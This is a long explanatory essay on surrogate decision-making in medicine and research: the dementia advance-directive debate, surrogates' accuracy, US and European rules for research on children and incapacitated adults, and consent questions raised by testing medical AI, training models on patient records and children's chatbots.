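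In fact she only made a remark, so an American surrogate would turn to substituted judgment, which means choosing what Joan would choose in her present circumstances if she had capacity. On the simplest reading, Peter knows what she would have chosen and should refuse the antibiotics. But a woman with capacity would not be in Joan's present circumstances. Peter could imagine her at 70, dreading dementia, or at 70 after someone had shown her a film of her contented life at 84. These two women might choose differently, and the standard doesn't specify which of them he should consult.

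The traditional best-interests standard favours treating Joan, because the treatment is simple, it works and it would preserve a life she enjoys. Under section 4, her doctors would also have to weigh the remark. They would probably still treat her, because the remark was so casual and the treatment is so light.

### The earlier self and the present one

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known defence of following a person's earlier wishes. He wrote in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that others can see a person with dementia as she is now or in the light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the final stage. He developed the argument in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the example of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had met. She painted the same picture every day, seemed to read her mystery novel in random order, and struck the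 student as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and he thought doctors should follow it.

*Advance Directives* (Carter 2022) sets out two arguments of Dworkin's, one of which concerns autonomy. Dworkin thought we respect people's choices because people have a capacity to shape their lives around their own sense of what matters. A common explanation is that each person knows best what is good for her, but this is often false, as it is for smokers. Margo has lost the capacity Dworkin describes, so respecting it means respecting her last important use of it, which was the directive.

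Dworkin's other argument is about what is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things such as music or a garden, from critical interests, which are interests in having one's life go the way one values. A critical interest can outlast any awareness of it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. In the same way, Dworkin argued, it can be bad for Margo to spend her last years in a condition she thought degrading, even though she no longer minds. Following the directive therefore serves both her best interests and her autonomy, so the two do not conflict.

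Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagreed. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their deaths. She had earlier argued that a surrogate can affect only the present and the future, so although it may be sad that a patient's past interests went unfulfilled, nobody can now put that right. She also drew on the theory that a person survives only as long as their psychology continues. On that theory, severe dementia could leave a new person in the patient's body, and the earlier person would have no authority to bind the new one.

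Neither point is enough by itself. People often carry out the wishes of the dead, such as burying a man beside his wife, and they do not think it futile. The point about identity would have strange consequences, because if Joan at 84 were a different person from Joan at 70, Peter would not be her son and her savings would belong to somebody else. Dworkin held that identity survives dementia. Some philosophers accept that the earlier person may be gone and still give her authority. Buchanan and Brock suggested that someone who turns into a being without the capacities of a person keeps something like a property right over what happens to that being. This is hard to accept when that being is conscious and enjoying the radio.

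The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska makes a better objection to Dworkin. She pointed out that his idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them, and that dementia often damages the second long before the first. Suppose Joan can't organise a day around caring for her son Peter, but she worries when he looks tired and is ashamed that she can no longer make him tea. She cares about his welfare, not just her own feelings about it. In Jaworska's view, the present interests of someone who can still value things in this way have authority, and the surrogate should help her act on them.

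Dworkin could reply that such values are not genuine. Nobody holds a person to strange new convictions she announces while on a hallucinogen, and dementia alters the mind too. Carter develops this reply on his behalf, then rejects the standard behind it, that authentic values must fit into a coherent life story. Illness, bereavement and changes of mind disrupt most people's stories, and we do not treat their new values as fake. The drug comparison also fails because the drug wears off and leaves a person who wants her old values respected, while no such person will return in Joan's case. Carter concludes that a surrogate should overrule the directive of someone like Margo when a painless treatment would save her life.

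Some patients, however, can no longer value anything and feel only pleasure and discomfort. The philosopher Jeff McMahan would let the earlier person's interests prevail in such cases, because they belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Jaworska would not always agree. She argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that had otherwise gone well, while survival is a vital interest of whoever is alive now. Her answer depends on what is at stake on each side, which seems right. It would let the patient's earlier wishes prevail when she has little to gain from treatment, for example if keeping her alive meant repeated trips to hospital and restraints to stop her pulling out a drip.

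Joan should therefore get her antibiotics. But if present contentment always overrode an earlier refusal, nobody could make an effective refusal that covered dementia, and people who dread the illness would lose something they value now. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) calls for limiting the power of directives rather than abolishing them. One sensible limit would be to ask whether the person foresaw the conflict. A directive stating that it applies "even if I seem happy" deserves more weight than a remark in a car, although Jaworska's objection would still apply to it. A preference predictor could not settle the dispute, because even a perfect one would show only what Joan's earlier self would have chosen.

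### People who never had capacity

Substituted judgment relies on evidence from a person's past about what they would choose, and Joseph Saikewicz's past provided none. He was 67, had spent most of his life in state institutions and had a mental age of under three. When he developed leukaemia, doctors estimated that chemotherapy had a 30 to 50% chance of producing a remission, which would probably last two to thirteen months. Most patients who could choose would have accepted the chemotherapy.

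The Massachusetts court nevertheless approved leaving him untreated, and it described this as his own choice. It held that the right question was what Saikewicz would decide if he were competent but took into account that he was, and would remain, incompetent. If treated, he would suffer severe side effects without understanding why people were hurting him, and staff would probably have to restrain him.

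The court asked what Saikewicz would have chosen if he had capacity, but there is no fact about that, because he would have had a different life, perhaps with a trade, a religion and a fear of death. The judges actually considered how the treatment would feel to someone who could not understand it, which is a good question but belongs to the best-interests test. They avoided that label for a respectable reason. They wanted him to have the same right to refuse as anyone else, and under a crude best-interests test, he would have been given chemotherapy because most people want it. But their approach gave an outsider's judgment the authority of a choice he had never made.

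The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite approach in *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007). Three women with intellectual disabilities had sued the city, alleging that its officials had consented to abortions for two of them and elective eye surgery for the third without consulting those who represented them and, in the case of one abortion, without obtaining a substituted judgment from a court. The trial judge ordered the city to follow the known wishes of all such patients. The appeals court reversed this in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. It held that under the city's law, a patient's wishes govern if she once had capacity and others can ascertain them. If she never had capacity, officials may act on a good-faith belief about her best interests. The ruling upheld the city's 2003 policy but did not decide whether the earlier operations had been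 lawful, and the women's claims about them continued for years.

The court had a point, because a woman who has never understood what an appendix is may refuse to have hers removed, and letting her refusal decide the matter could kill her. But even when her wishes can't settle the decision, they may be excellent evidence of what is good for her. If she loves to dance and one of two treatments would make her unsteady, her surrogate has a strong reason to choose the other, whatever a reasonable person would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that best interests, properly applied to someone like her, can look very much like substituted judgment, because much of what is good for people is getting what they care about. The surrogate may still have to overrule her, for instance when one thing she wants would destroy several others. A generic standard based on what a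 reasonable person would prefer makes sense only for infants and people with the most severe brain damage, who have no point of view to reconstruct. When an operation is as intimate as an abortion, a surrogate can hardly claim to know what is best for a woman without trying to find out what she wants.

### How often surrogates get it right

For people who once had capacity, substituted judgment assumes that a surrogate can tell what they would have chosen. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that tested this assumption. Researchers typically described an imagined illness to a patient, such as a stroke that left her in a coma and on a ventilator, and asked whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped. Separately, they asked her surrogate to predict her answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate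 pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

That is a modest score, since random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right. The usual remedies did not help. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

The result depends on the questions surrogates are asked, though. In their later paper, Shalowitz and colleagues looked at a subset of the same scenarios in which surrogates were right 78% of the time, probably because the situations were more familiar. More than 90% of the original scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive, and a son who gets those wrong might still know which care home his mother would hate.

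Researchers also cannot run this test on real cases, because a patient who has lost capacity cannot tell them the right answer. The studies measured whether surrogates could match a capable person's opinion about a condition she had usually never experienced. Where the two disagreed, she may sometimes have been the one who was wrong about what she would want. But real surrogates are often exhausted and grieving, so their accuracy could be worse than 68%. In Joan's case, a perfect score would show only that Peter knew what she would have said at 70.

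### Whose values surrogates apply

Surrogates can also go wrong by using their own values. In October 2026, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* with nearly 6,000 American adults. Each respondent read about two unconscious 85-year-olds in hospital with a sudden, severe illness, one of whom had dementia, and recommended what the patient's surrogate should do. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had an advance directive and what it requested. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, an article from the University of Colorado, reports how often respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment:

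| The patient's directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Requested life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requested comfort-focused care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

Most respondents would have overridden a patient with dementia who had asked in writing to be kept alive, but very few would have overridden one who had asked for comfort. Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for others, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). The vignettes did not mention the patient's chance of survival, the severity of the dementia or her quality of life before she fell ill, so respondents had to guess. The researchers suspect that some wrongly assumed nobody can live well with dementia.

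In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) gave 1,445 respondents more information, telling them what condition the patient would be in after treatment. About seven in ten respected a request for life-extending treatment from a patient with dementia, and about nine in ten respected a request for comfort care. When the patient was bedridden but mentally well, respondents were more likely to respect a request for life-extending treatment than one for comfort care, which nearly a quarter overruled. When the patient had been unsure what she wanted, respondents tended to choose what they would want themselves. The size of the effect depends on how researchers describe the case, but in both experiments dementia made people more willing to let the patient die.

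These respondents were advising imaginary surrogates about strangers. A daughter who sees her mother every week may be less likely to assume that her mother's life is miserable. But familiarity might not remove the bias, since comments from the 2024 respondents suggested that those with personal experience of dementia were more willing to overrule a patient who had wanted to live.

The bias is relevant to the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser. Someone in Peter's position has an old refusal to consider and probably a general feeling that dementia is a fate worse than death. Both push him towards withholding the antibiotics. He is most likely to overlook Joan's present enjoyment of life, so somebody, perhaps the carer who knows her best, should describe her current days to him before anyone asks what she would have wanted.

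### What the errors mean for families

The 68% figure undermines one common argument for letting relatives decide, that they know what the patient would choose. That does not mean someone else should decide instead. Several studies found that doctors predicted patients' preferences even less accurately than surrogates did, and bioethicists proposed preference predictors partly because they hoped to do better than both.

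Shalowitz and colleagues list three reasons besides accuracy to rely on families: respect for the people closest to the patient, the effect of the decision on them, and the patient's own preference about who should decide. A woman may want her husband to choose for her even though she knows he might choose wrongly, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result. The evidence of inaccuracy therefore matters less for an agent she appointed than for a relative assigned from a statutory list.

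Concern for relatives is not always a reason to leave the decision to them. HealthDay's *Proxy Decision Makers May Have Lasting Emotional Burden* describes a 2011 review by David Wendler and Annette Rid of 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, which found that making treatment decisions often affected surrogates badly for months, and sometimes for years. Some might be relieved to share the decision, while others would feel worse if a hospital took it from them, and researchers had not established which was more common.

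Doctors can reduce both the errors and the burden by changing what they ask. Asking Peter "What do you want us to do?" encourages him to apply his own values and then to feel responsible for a death. He could more easily answer questions about what Joan said in the car, how seriously she seemed to mean it, and what she was like when he visited last Sunday.

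## What research rules let one person agree to for another

A surrogate can usually justify approving a treatment by saying it should help the party they represent, but often can't say this of research, which aims at knowledge and may benefit strangers instead. In *Medical Research and Dependent People*, the philosopher Kevin McDonnell describes a study in which the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, took blood from 572 healthy children to compare it with adults' blood. None of the children needed the test, but doctors who rely on adult figures can badly harm a sick child, for instance by giving an infant the wrong amount of fluid.

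Best interests alone cannot justify a study that puts a needle in children without enough benefit to them to make up for it, since each child would be slightly better off not taking part. Substituted judgment cannot justify it either, because a toddler has no settled wishes about science. An adult's surrogate may know more, for example that the patient gave blood for years and joined every study her doctor mentioned. Even so, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a study in which surrogates correctly identified patients' wishes about joining research in only a little over half of cases.

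### Whether a parent may volunteer a child

In the 1970s two American theologians, Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick, argued over whether parents may enrol children in research that offers the children no benefit. Ramsey held that they may not. *Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children* (Byrne, 1979) explains that he saw research as a partnership between "joint adventurers", which only the volunteer's own consent could create. In his view, a parent who tries to supply that consent treats the child as an adult. He also thought that parents hold their authority in trust for the child's protection and break that trust if they use it for other people's benefit. The law protects people from unwanted touching even when it does no damage, and Ramsey, who was not mainly worried about harm, thought children deserved the same protection from researchers.

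McCormick first asked why a parent may consent to a child's ordinary treatment. He answered that the child would agree if he could, because life and health are goods that everyone ought to pursue. He argued that people also ought to help others when the burden on them is minimal, so the child would agree to a harmless study too, and his parents may consent on that basis. McCormick applied this only to studies with no discernible risk, no notable pain or inconvenience, and a real prospect of helping others.

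But people do not always agree to what they ought to do. A man may have a duty to give blood, but a nurse still may not put a needle in his arm without his consent. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which the US Congress had set up to develop research guidelines, raised this objection in *Research Involving Children* (1977). The report adds that if duty were enough, researchers could conscript adults as well, which McCormick was willing to accept. The parents' agreement would also be redundant, because the child's duty would be enough. Another theologian, William May, denied that small children have duties at all. He thought that even ordinary treatment rests on the parents' obligation to look after the child, and that nobody needs to presume the child's consent.

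Ramsey's position is hard to accept too. It would stop a researcher from giving toddlers a puzzle, and it gives no weight to an eight-year-old's wish to help. William Bartholome, who wrote a paper for the Commission, proposed that taking part could benefit children by teaching them to help others. That might justify some studies of schoolchildren, but not of infants, who are too young to learn this.

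Most of the commissioners settled on a simpler justification. Parents direct their children's lives, and they allow skiing and contact sports despite some risk and debatable benefits. Permission to join a study is another use of the same authority. This is the most convincing answer because it does not rely on the child having agreed to anything. However, children usually enjoy skiing and rarely enjoy blood tests, so the comparison justifies imposing only small burdens.

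In 2001 Maryland's highest court came close to Ramsey's view in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*. Researchers in Baltimore had compared ways of reducing lead paint in houses, partly by testing the blood of small children who lived there. The court held that parents cannot consent to research that offers a child no treatment and poses any risk to the child's health. It later explained that "any risk" meant any risk beyond a minimal one.

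### The American rules for children

In 1983 HHS, the US health department, turned most of the Commission's proposals into regulations for research that it conducts or funds. Before a study can begin, a review board, which is the American name for a research ethics committee, must place it in one of four categories:

| Section | Risk allowed | Benefit required | Parents' permission | Child's assent |
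|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | Minimal | None for the child | One parent can be enough | Needed from children able to give it |
| 46.405 | More than minimal, if the benefit to the child justifies it | A prospect of direct benefit, with a balance of benefit and risk at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent can be enough | Needed from children able to give it, unless the study offers an important benefit unavailable elsewhere |
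| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal | Vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Both parents, with exceptions such as death or sole custody | Needed from children able to give it |
| 46.407 | No fixed limit | A reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children | Both parents, with the same exceptions | Needed from children able to give it |

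Minimal risk is risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. The Commission's examples included questionnaires, developmental tests and blood samples. The Commission meant the daily life of healthy children, but the final regulations left out the word "healthy". Without that word, painful procedures could count as minimal risk for a child with cancer who has them so often that they have become routine.

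Section 46.405 covers, for example, a trial of a new drug for children whose leukaemia has not responded to any existing drug. The new drug's possible benefit can justify only the risks of taking it and of monitoring its effects. The Commission thought the board should separately assess any procedure done only for research, such as taking an extra sample of spinal fluid. Otherwise researchers could use the possible benefit of a treatment to justify almost any procedure they added to the trial.

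Section 46.406 is the most controversial. It requires studies to involve experiences similar to those the children already have or can expect. A girl who has had several bone marrow samples taken knows what another would feel like, so her assent means more. But the section lets researchers expose sick children to more risk than healthy ones for the sake of other people. Two of the eleven commissioners dissented from the recommendation behind it.

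Section 46.407 is for exceptional cases, such as an epidemic in which children urgently need a vaccine. A local board cannot approve such a study by itself. The health secretary must consult experts, allow the public to comment and then decide.

The regulations give a child's dissent less weight than the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted to require assent from the age of seven, and to make any child's objection binding unless the study offered an important benefit unavailable elsewhere. The regulations set no age, and boards need not require assent from children too young to be consulted. A two-year-old who objects therefore has no formal veto, even when the study will not benefit him.

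Children in state care have extra protection because they may have no parent to refuse for them. They can join studies in the last two categories only if the research concerns their status as wards or takes place in a setting, such as a school, where most of the children taking part are not wards. Each child must also have an advocate who is independent of the researchers and of the organisation acting as guardian.

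### Helsinki and the European rules for adults

HHS has no equivalent rules for adults who lack capacity. It proposed some in 1978 but never adopted them, and it relies largely on state law to determine who may agree for these adults. International ethics codes and European law are more specific.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised October 2024) is an ethical code for medical research. Under the 2024 text, people who cannot consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them or involves only minimal risk and burden. Their legal representative must consent, taking account of any preferences and values the participant has expressed. Researchers must also seek assent from participants able to give it, and should respect their dissent.

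The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation is binding law but covers only trials of medicines. It also requires that the trial relate directly to a condition the person has, and that researchers be unable to get equally valid data from people who can consent. Neither the person nor the representative may receive payment beyond expenses and lost earnings. If the trial offers the person no direct benefit, it must concern a life-threatening or debilitating condition, benefit others who have it, and pose only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment.

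Comparing a study with the patient's standard treatment could allow more risk than the American definition does. For a man whose standard treatment is chemotherapy, a week of nausea may look minor, although it would be a large burden compared with daily life.

The EU regulation also gives dissent limited protection. Researchers must respect an explicit refusal from someone who can form an opinion and assess the information about the trial. A woman with dementia who pulls out a drip may not meet that test. English law protects her better in research other than medicines trials. Section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act bars researchers from doing anything to which she appears to object, including by resisting, unless they are protecting her from harm or reducing her pain or discomfort. This is the right standard because people need less understanding to object than to consent.

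### Research when nobody can agree in time

A man in cardiac arrest cannot consent, and his wife may be an hour away. If researchers always had to wait for her, they could hardly test treatments for cardiac arrest. The US Food and Drug Administration's 1996 rule, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II*, therefore created an exception for emergency research.

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows research without consent only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part offers them a prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must also show that they could neither obtain consent in time nor identify likely patients in advance. They must estimate how long the treatment could still work and, within that time, try to reach the patient's legal representative. If they cannot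 reach one, they must, if feasible, look for another family member and ask whether that person objects. This relative has no legal power to consent but can keep the patient out of the study by objecting.

Before the study begins, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and that the patients will come from. They must also publicise their plans and the expected risks and benefits, and later the results. An independent committee monitors the data. Researchers must tell the patient or family about the study as soon as they can, and either may end the patient's participation.

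Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for its researchers, overstates the role of community consultation when it describes it as the community in essence giving consent. The regulation gives the community no vote, and a public meeting cannot waive an individual's rights. Consultation can still reveal objections the researchers did not expect and warn people who want to opt out. In a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme that began in 2003, residents could opt out by wearing a blue bracelet. But somebody who had never heard of the trial, or was driving through from another state, had no real opportunity to refuse.

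The EU's emergency rule for medicines trials allows only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The American rule requires community consultation, which the EU rule does not, but it allows any risks that are reasonable in the circumstances. The EU's limit probably protects an unconscious patient better than a consultation he took no part in.

### Why a surrogate's permission is only one lock

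In research, a surrogate's permission is only one of several requirements. The limit on risk applies even if a parent would accept more risk for their child. An ethics committee with no stake in the results must also approve the study, and in many cases the child can refuse to take part.

In research on children, the parents, the ethics committee and the child can each catch different mistakes. Parents know their child, but they may not understand the study's design and may feel indebted to the doctor running it. The committee's members can judge the design, though they have never met the child. The child may not understand the study or the forms, but he knows when something hurts or frightens him. Animal ethics committees usually work without a surrogate who can refuse on behalf of an individual animal.

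Review boards have to interpret the limit on risk, so it can vary from one board to another. In 2004 Seema Shah and colleagues published a survey of 188 chairs of American review boards. When asked about an allergy skin test on healthy children, 23% called the risk minimal, 43% called it a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% thought it was greater than that. The same child could therefore be eligible for a study at one hospital but not at another.

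Even so, the arrangement answers much of Ramsey's objection. A parent's permission does not need the moral force of the child's own consent if the parent can only enroll the child in studies that others have already found to be either potentially beneficial or nearly harmless. But the arrangement does not answer his claim that using a child for the benefit of others is wrong even when it is harmless, and anyone who accepts that claim will think all these rules are too permissive.

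### Testing an AI system on patients who cannot consent

Suppose Joan's pneumonia leads to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and she becomes too confused to understand anything about research. Her hospital is testing an AI system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Half the patients receive the usual care. Doctors treating the other half see the system's recommendations and can reject them.

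In England, Peter could not consent to this trial for Joan, but the researchers would normally have to consult him. If he advised them that she would probably have declined, they would have to leave her out. He would have a veto over her taking part, though he has none over her treatment. The trial would also have to concern a condition that affects her mind or brain, or the treatment of that condition. The researchers would need reason to believe that they could not do it as well with patients who have capacity.

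In the EU, a trial of medical software would usually come under the rules for devices. The rule set out in Advisera's *Clinical investigations on incapacitated subjects* resembles the rule for medicines but is stricter about benefit. Researchers must have scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to the incapacitated person that outweighs the risks, so a benefit to future patients is not enough.

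The hospital can gather some of that evidence without affecting anyone's care. It can first run the system without showing doctors its recommendations, and compare them with what the doctors did and how the patients fared. It can then try the system on patients who can consent. For research on children, the Commission similarly recommended studying adults first, then older children, then infants.

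Good predictions do not guarantee a benefit to patients. In a study published in 2021, researchers in Copenhagen tested software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93% of cardiac arrests with the software's alerts and 91% without them, a difference that could have been due to chance, even though the software on its own had identified more cases than the dispatchers. The direct benefit in such a trial depends on what people do with the output, which a silent test cannot measure.

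If researchers left out everyone like Joan and tested a system only on patients who can consent, it might work badly for those with dementia or delirium, just as figures from adults can mislead doctors treating infants. The case for including her is strongest once the system has passed the earlier tests and the remaining question is whether it works for patients like her.

Dissent offers Joan little protection here because, although she can push away a needle, she cannot react to a recommendation on a doctor's screen. Peter and the committee therefore need to ask more about what the system could change in her care and find out whether its maker will update it during the trial, because they approved a particular version. The EU already requires a new authorisation before researchers substantially modify a medicines trial, and it would make sense to treat a major software update the same way.

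### Training a model on patients' records

Hospitals may also use records from children and incapacitated adults to train a model, sometimes without a surrogate's permission. If researchers cannot readily identify anyone from the data, the American rules do not treat the work as research on human subjects. If they can identify people, a review board may often waive consent for a minimal-risk study that would be impracticable without the waiver. HHS lets boards waive parents' permission and children's assent on the same grounds. Counsel Stack's *Protection of Human Subjects* shows that FDA's regulations now also contain an exception for minimal-risk studies.

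McCormick's argument is stronger here than it was for blood tests, because the patients feel no pain, the risk to each is usually small, and a model trained without children's records might work badly for them. But the argument depends on benefit to others, so it is weaker if a company keeps the model to itself and charges prices many hospitals cannot afford.

Training a language model on personal records can carry more than a small risk. Notes about abuse or mental illness can identify a child even without her name, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. In 1977 the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects wrote that research carries more than minimal risk if it shares information with people or institutions that may use it against the subjects. By that standard, a review board should not treat a project as minimal risk if an insurer could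 obtain the records and use them to deny someone coverage.

In 2025 researchers in England were training a model called Foresight on de-identified health data from about 57 million people, who must have included millions of children and many adults without capacity. NHS England, which runs the health service there, paused the work after doctors' organisations objected that family doctors had supplied data for research on COVID-19. No surrogate had any part in the decision, so the objection came from professionals who looked after the records.

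An opt-out would give families some control. In England, parents can opt a child under 13 out of the use of confidential records for research and planning, and an attorney or deputy can do the same for an adult without capacity. However, this opt-out does not generally cover anonymised data, and it does not help patients who have nobody to make the choice for them. The committee could appoint an independent advocate for these patients, as American review boards must for wards in some studies.

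A girl whose parents enrolled her in a study can withdraw when she grows up, and American researchers who still hold her identifiable data generally need her own consent to keep using it unless a review board waives that requirement. But developers cannot easily remove the influence of her records from an already trained model. Timing therefore matters more than in most research, and any chance to refuse has to come before training.

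### When using an unproven system counts as research

The Commission defined research as a formal investigation designed to develop or contribute to general knowledge, and HHS uses much the same definition. Under these definitions, a hospital is doing research if it randomly assigns patients to an AI system and publishes the results. If it instead uses the system for every patient and never studies it, it is probably not doing research, although its patients face at least as much risk.

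Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a sepsis tool from Epic, which makes software for hospital records, by the time researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients. They reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Nobody had called the tool's use an experiment, but that did not make it any safer for the patients who could not consent. Epic later revised the tool.

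Strict rules for research can backfire if they lead hospitals to use an AI system without evaluating it. The Commission knew of this danger in medicine. It argued for research on children partly because doctors had harmed newborns with accepted but untested practices, and needed studies to find out, for example, how much oxygen to give.

Which rules apply can also depend on who pays for the research and what kind of software it tests. Suppose the company behind Joan's mattress sensor experiments on residents by setting different alarm thresholds in different care homes to see which prevents more falls. In the United States, HHS's rules would not apply if the company used only its own money, and FDA's would apply only if the sensor counted as a medical device. In England, the Mental Capacity Act would apply whoever paid, as long as the research was of a kind that would need consent from a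 resident with capacity.

The Declaration of Helsinki covers some uses of unproven interventions outside research. When doctors try such an intervention because the established options are inadequate, they should seek consent and expert advice, and then make the intervention the subject of research. They must not do this to avoid the protections given to research participants.

Hospitals could apply the same approach to AI by asking whether anyone has shown that a system works for the patients who will be exposed to it. For Joan, results from adults who were well enough to consent would not be sufficient. If there is no such evidence, hospitals should have an ethics committee review the system's use, tell surrogates that it is unproven and measure what happens to patients, even if this does not legally count as research.

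## Parents' consent when AI systems act on children

The law gives parents more freedom than it gives any other surrogate. A guardian who moved an elderly woman to another city to suit his own career would probably have to explain himself to a judge, but parents often move their children for the same reason without having to explain it to anyone. Companies that make AI products for children rely on this freedom whenever they ask a parent to click "I agree".

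### Where parents' authority comes from and where it stops

One justification for parents' authority is that small children need somebody to decide for them, and parents usually love their children, know them and have to live with the results. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who committed their children to mental hospitals. It presumed that affection leads parents to act in their children's best interests, but required a neutral person, such as a doctor, to check that the child needed to be there.

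Parents also have their own interest in raising their children, which includes passing on a language or a faith. This interest helps explain why a couple may raise their son on a remote farm even if he would do slightly better in town, but it is not strong enough to justify seriously harming him.

Children's best interests should guide their parents, but a couple with three children cannot always do what is best for each one. Outsiders therefore mostly leave parents alone until a decision threatens serious harm. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in 2004 that serious harm should also be the threshold for overruling parents' medical decisions. Once a treatment dispute reaches court, English judges can overrule parents without finding a risk of such harm. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, argued that a court could stop them from taking him abroad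 for experimental treatment only if doing so would cause him significant harm, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and applied the best-interests test.

Parents' authority also shrinks as the child grows up. Victoria Gillick, an English mother, challenged government guidance that sometimes let doctors prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985, by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent for that decision.

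Her agreement to treatment is then enough, but her refusal may be overruled. In 1992 the Court of Appeal approved moving a 16-year-old with anorexia to a specialist unit against her wishes. Research rules often accept a child's refusal as final but require more than her agreement to enrol her. This makes sense because refusing treatment can kill a child and refusing to join a study rarely does.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed another limit in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that some rights are held in trust for children, who cannot use them yet, though adults can already violate them. If doctors sterilised a healthy toddler, they would take away a choice she could have made 20 years later. The US Supreme Court had allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at about 14, and Feinberg worried that this might prepare the children for only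 one kind of life.

Critics reply that nobody can keep every option open. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day gains one possible career and loses the time she would need for several others. The more defensible version of Feinberg's idea is that parents need a strong reason to close off an important choice for good. This applies to data as well as surgery. A father who lets a company keep years of his daughter's private conversations may be giving away control she would have wanted at 18.

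### The consent rules for children's data

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* contains the detailed regulations, which cover services aimed at children and any other service whose operator actually knows it is collecting a child's data. A chatbot for the general public may therefore need no parent's consent until its operator learns that a user is under 13.

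The company must tell the parent what it will collect, how it will use the information and who else will receive it. It needs new consent if it materially changes any of this. The parent can later inspect the data, have it deleted and refuse further collection, though the company may then end the service. Under an exception that covers talking toys, a company may record a child's spoken question without consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately.

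The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended these regulations, and most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply. Voiceprints and facial templates now count as personal information. Companies must also let parents accept a service but refuse to have their child's data shared with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service. The Commission decided that sharing data to train AI is not integral, so companies need separate consent for it. But a company that trains its own model on children's chats isn't sharing them with a third party, so it can apparently rely on the parent's general consent if its notice described that use.

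The regulations list acceptable ways to verify a parent's consent:

| Method | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Signed form returned by post, fax or scan | Somebody signed it |
| Card or online payment that notifies the account holder | The person can use the account |
| Phone or video call with trained staff | The staff believed the caller |
| Government ID checked against a database | The ID details are real |
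| Multiple-choice questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the household | The person knows facts about an adult |
| Face matched to photo ID by software, then by a trained person | The ID belongs to the person on camera |
| Email or text message with a follow-up step, if the company does not disclose the child's data | Somebody controls that address or number |

Most of these methods provide evidence that an adult responded, but little evidence that the adult is the child's parent. Stricter checks would deter parents as well as impostors. One industry programme told the Commission that when a service offered verification by credit card, parents used it at most 11% of the time, even when they knew the charge would be refunded. The Commission no longer requires services to charge the card.

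In the European Union, Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, but lets each country lower it to 13. France chose 15, and the UK's version of the article uses 13. For younger children, companies must make "reasonable efforts" to verify that someone with parental responsibility agreed, but the article lists no methods. The article applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. The GDPR allows other grounds, such as the company's legitimate interests, so some parents are never asked.

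### What a parent's click authorises

Suppose Joan's son Peter also has a 12-year-old daughter, Ella, who wants a chatbot to help with her homework. Peter reads the notice and clicks "I agree", which allows the company to collect and use what Ella types. Neither COPPA nor Article 8 requires anyone to ask him about what the chatbot will tell her. He could not give a detailed answer anyway, because even the company does not know what it will say. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports, for example, that OpenAI's protections for teenagers cannot guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

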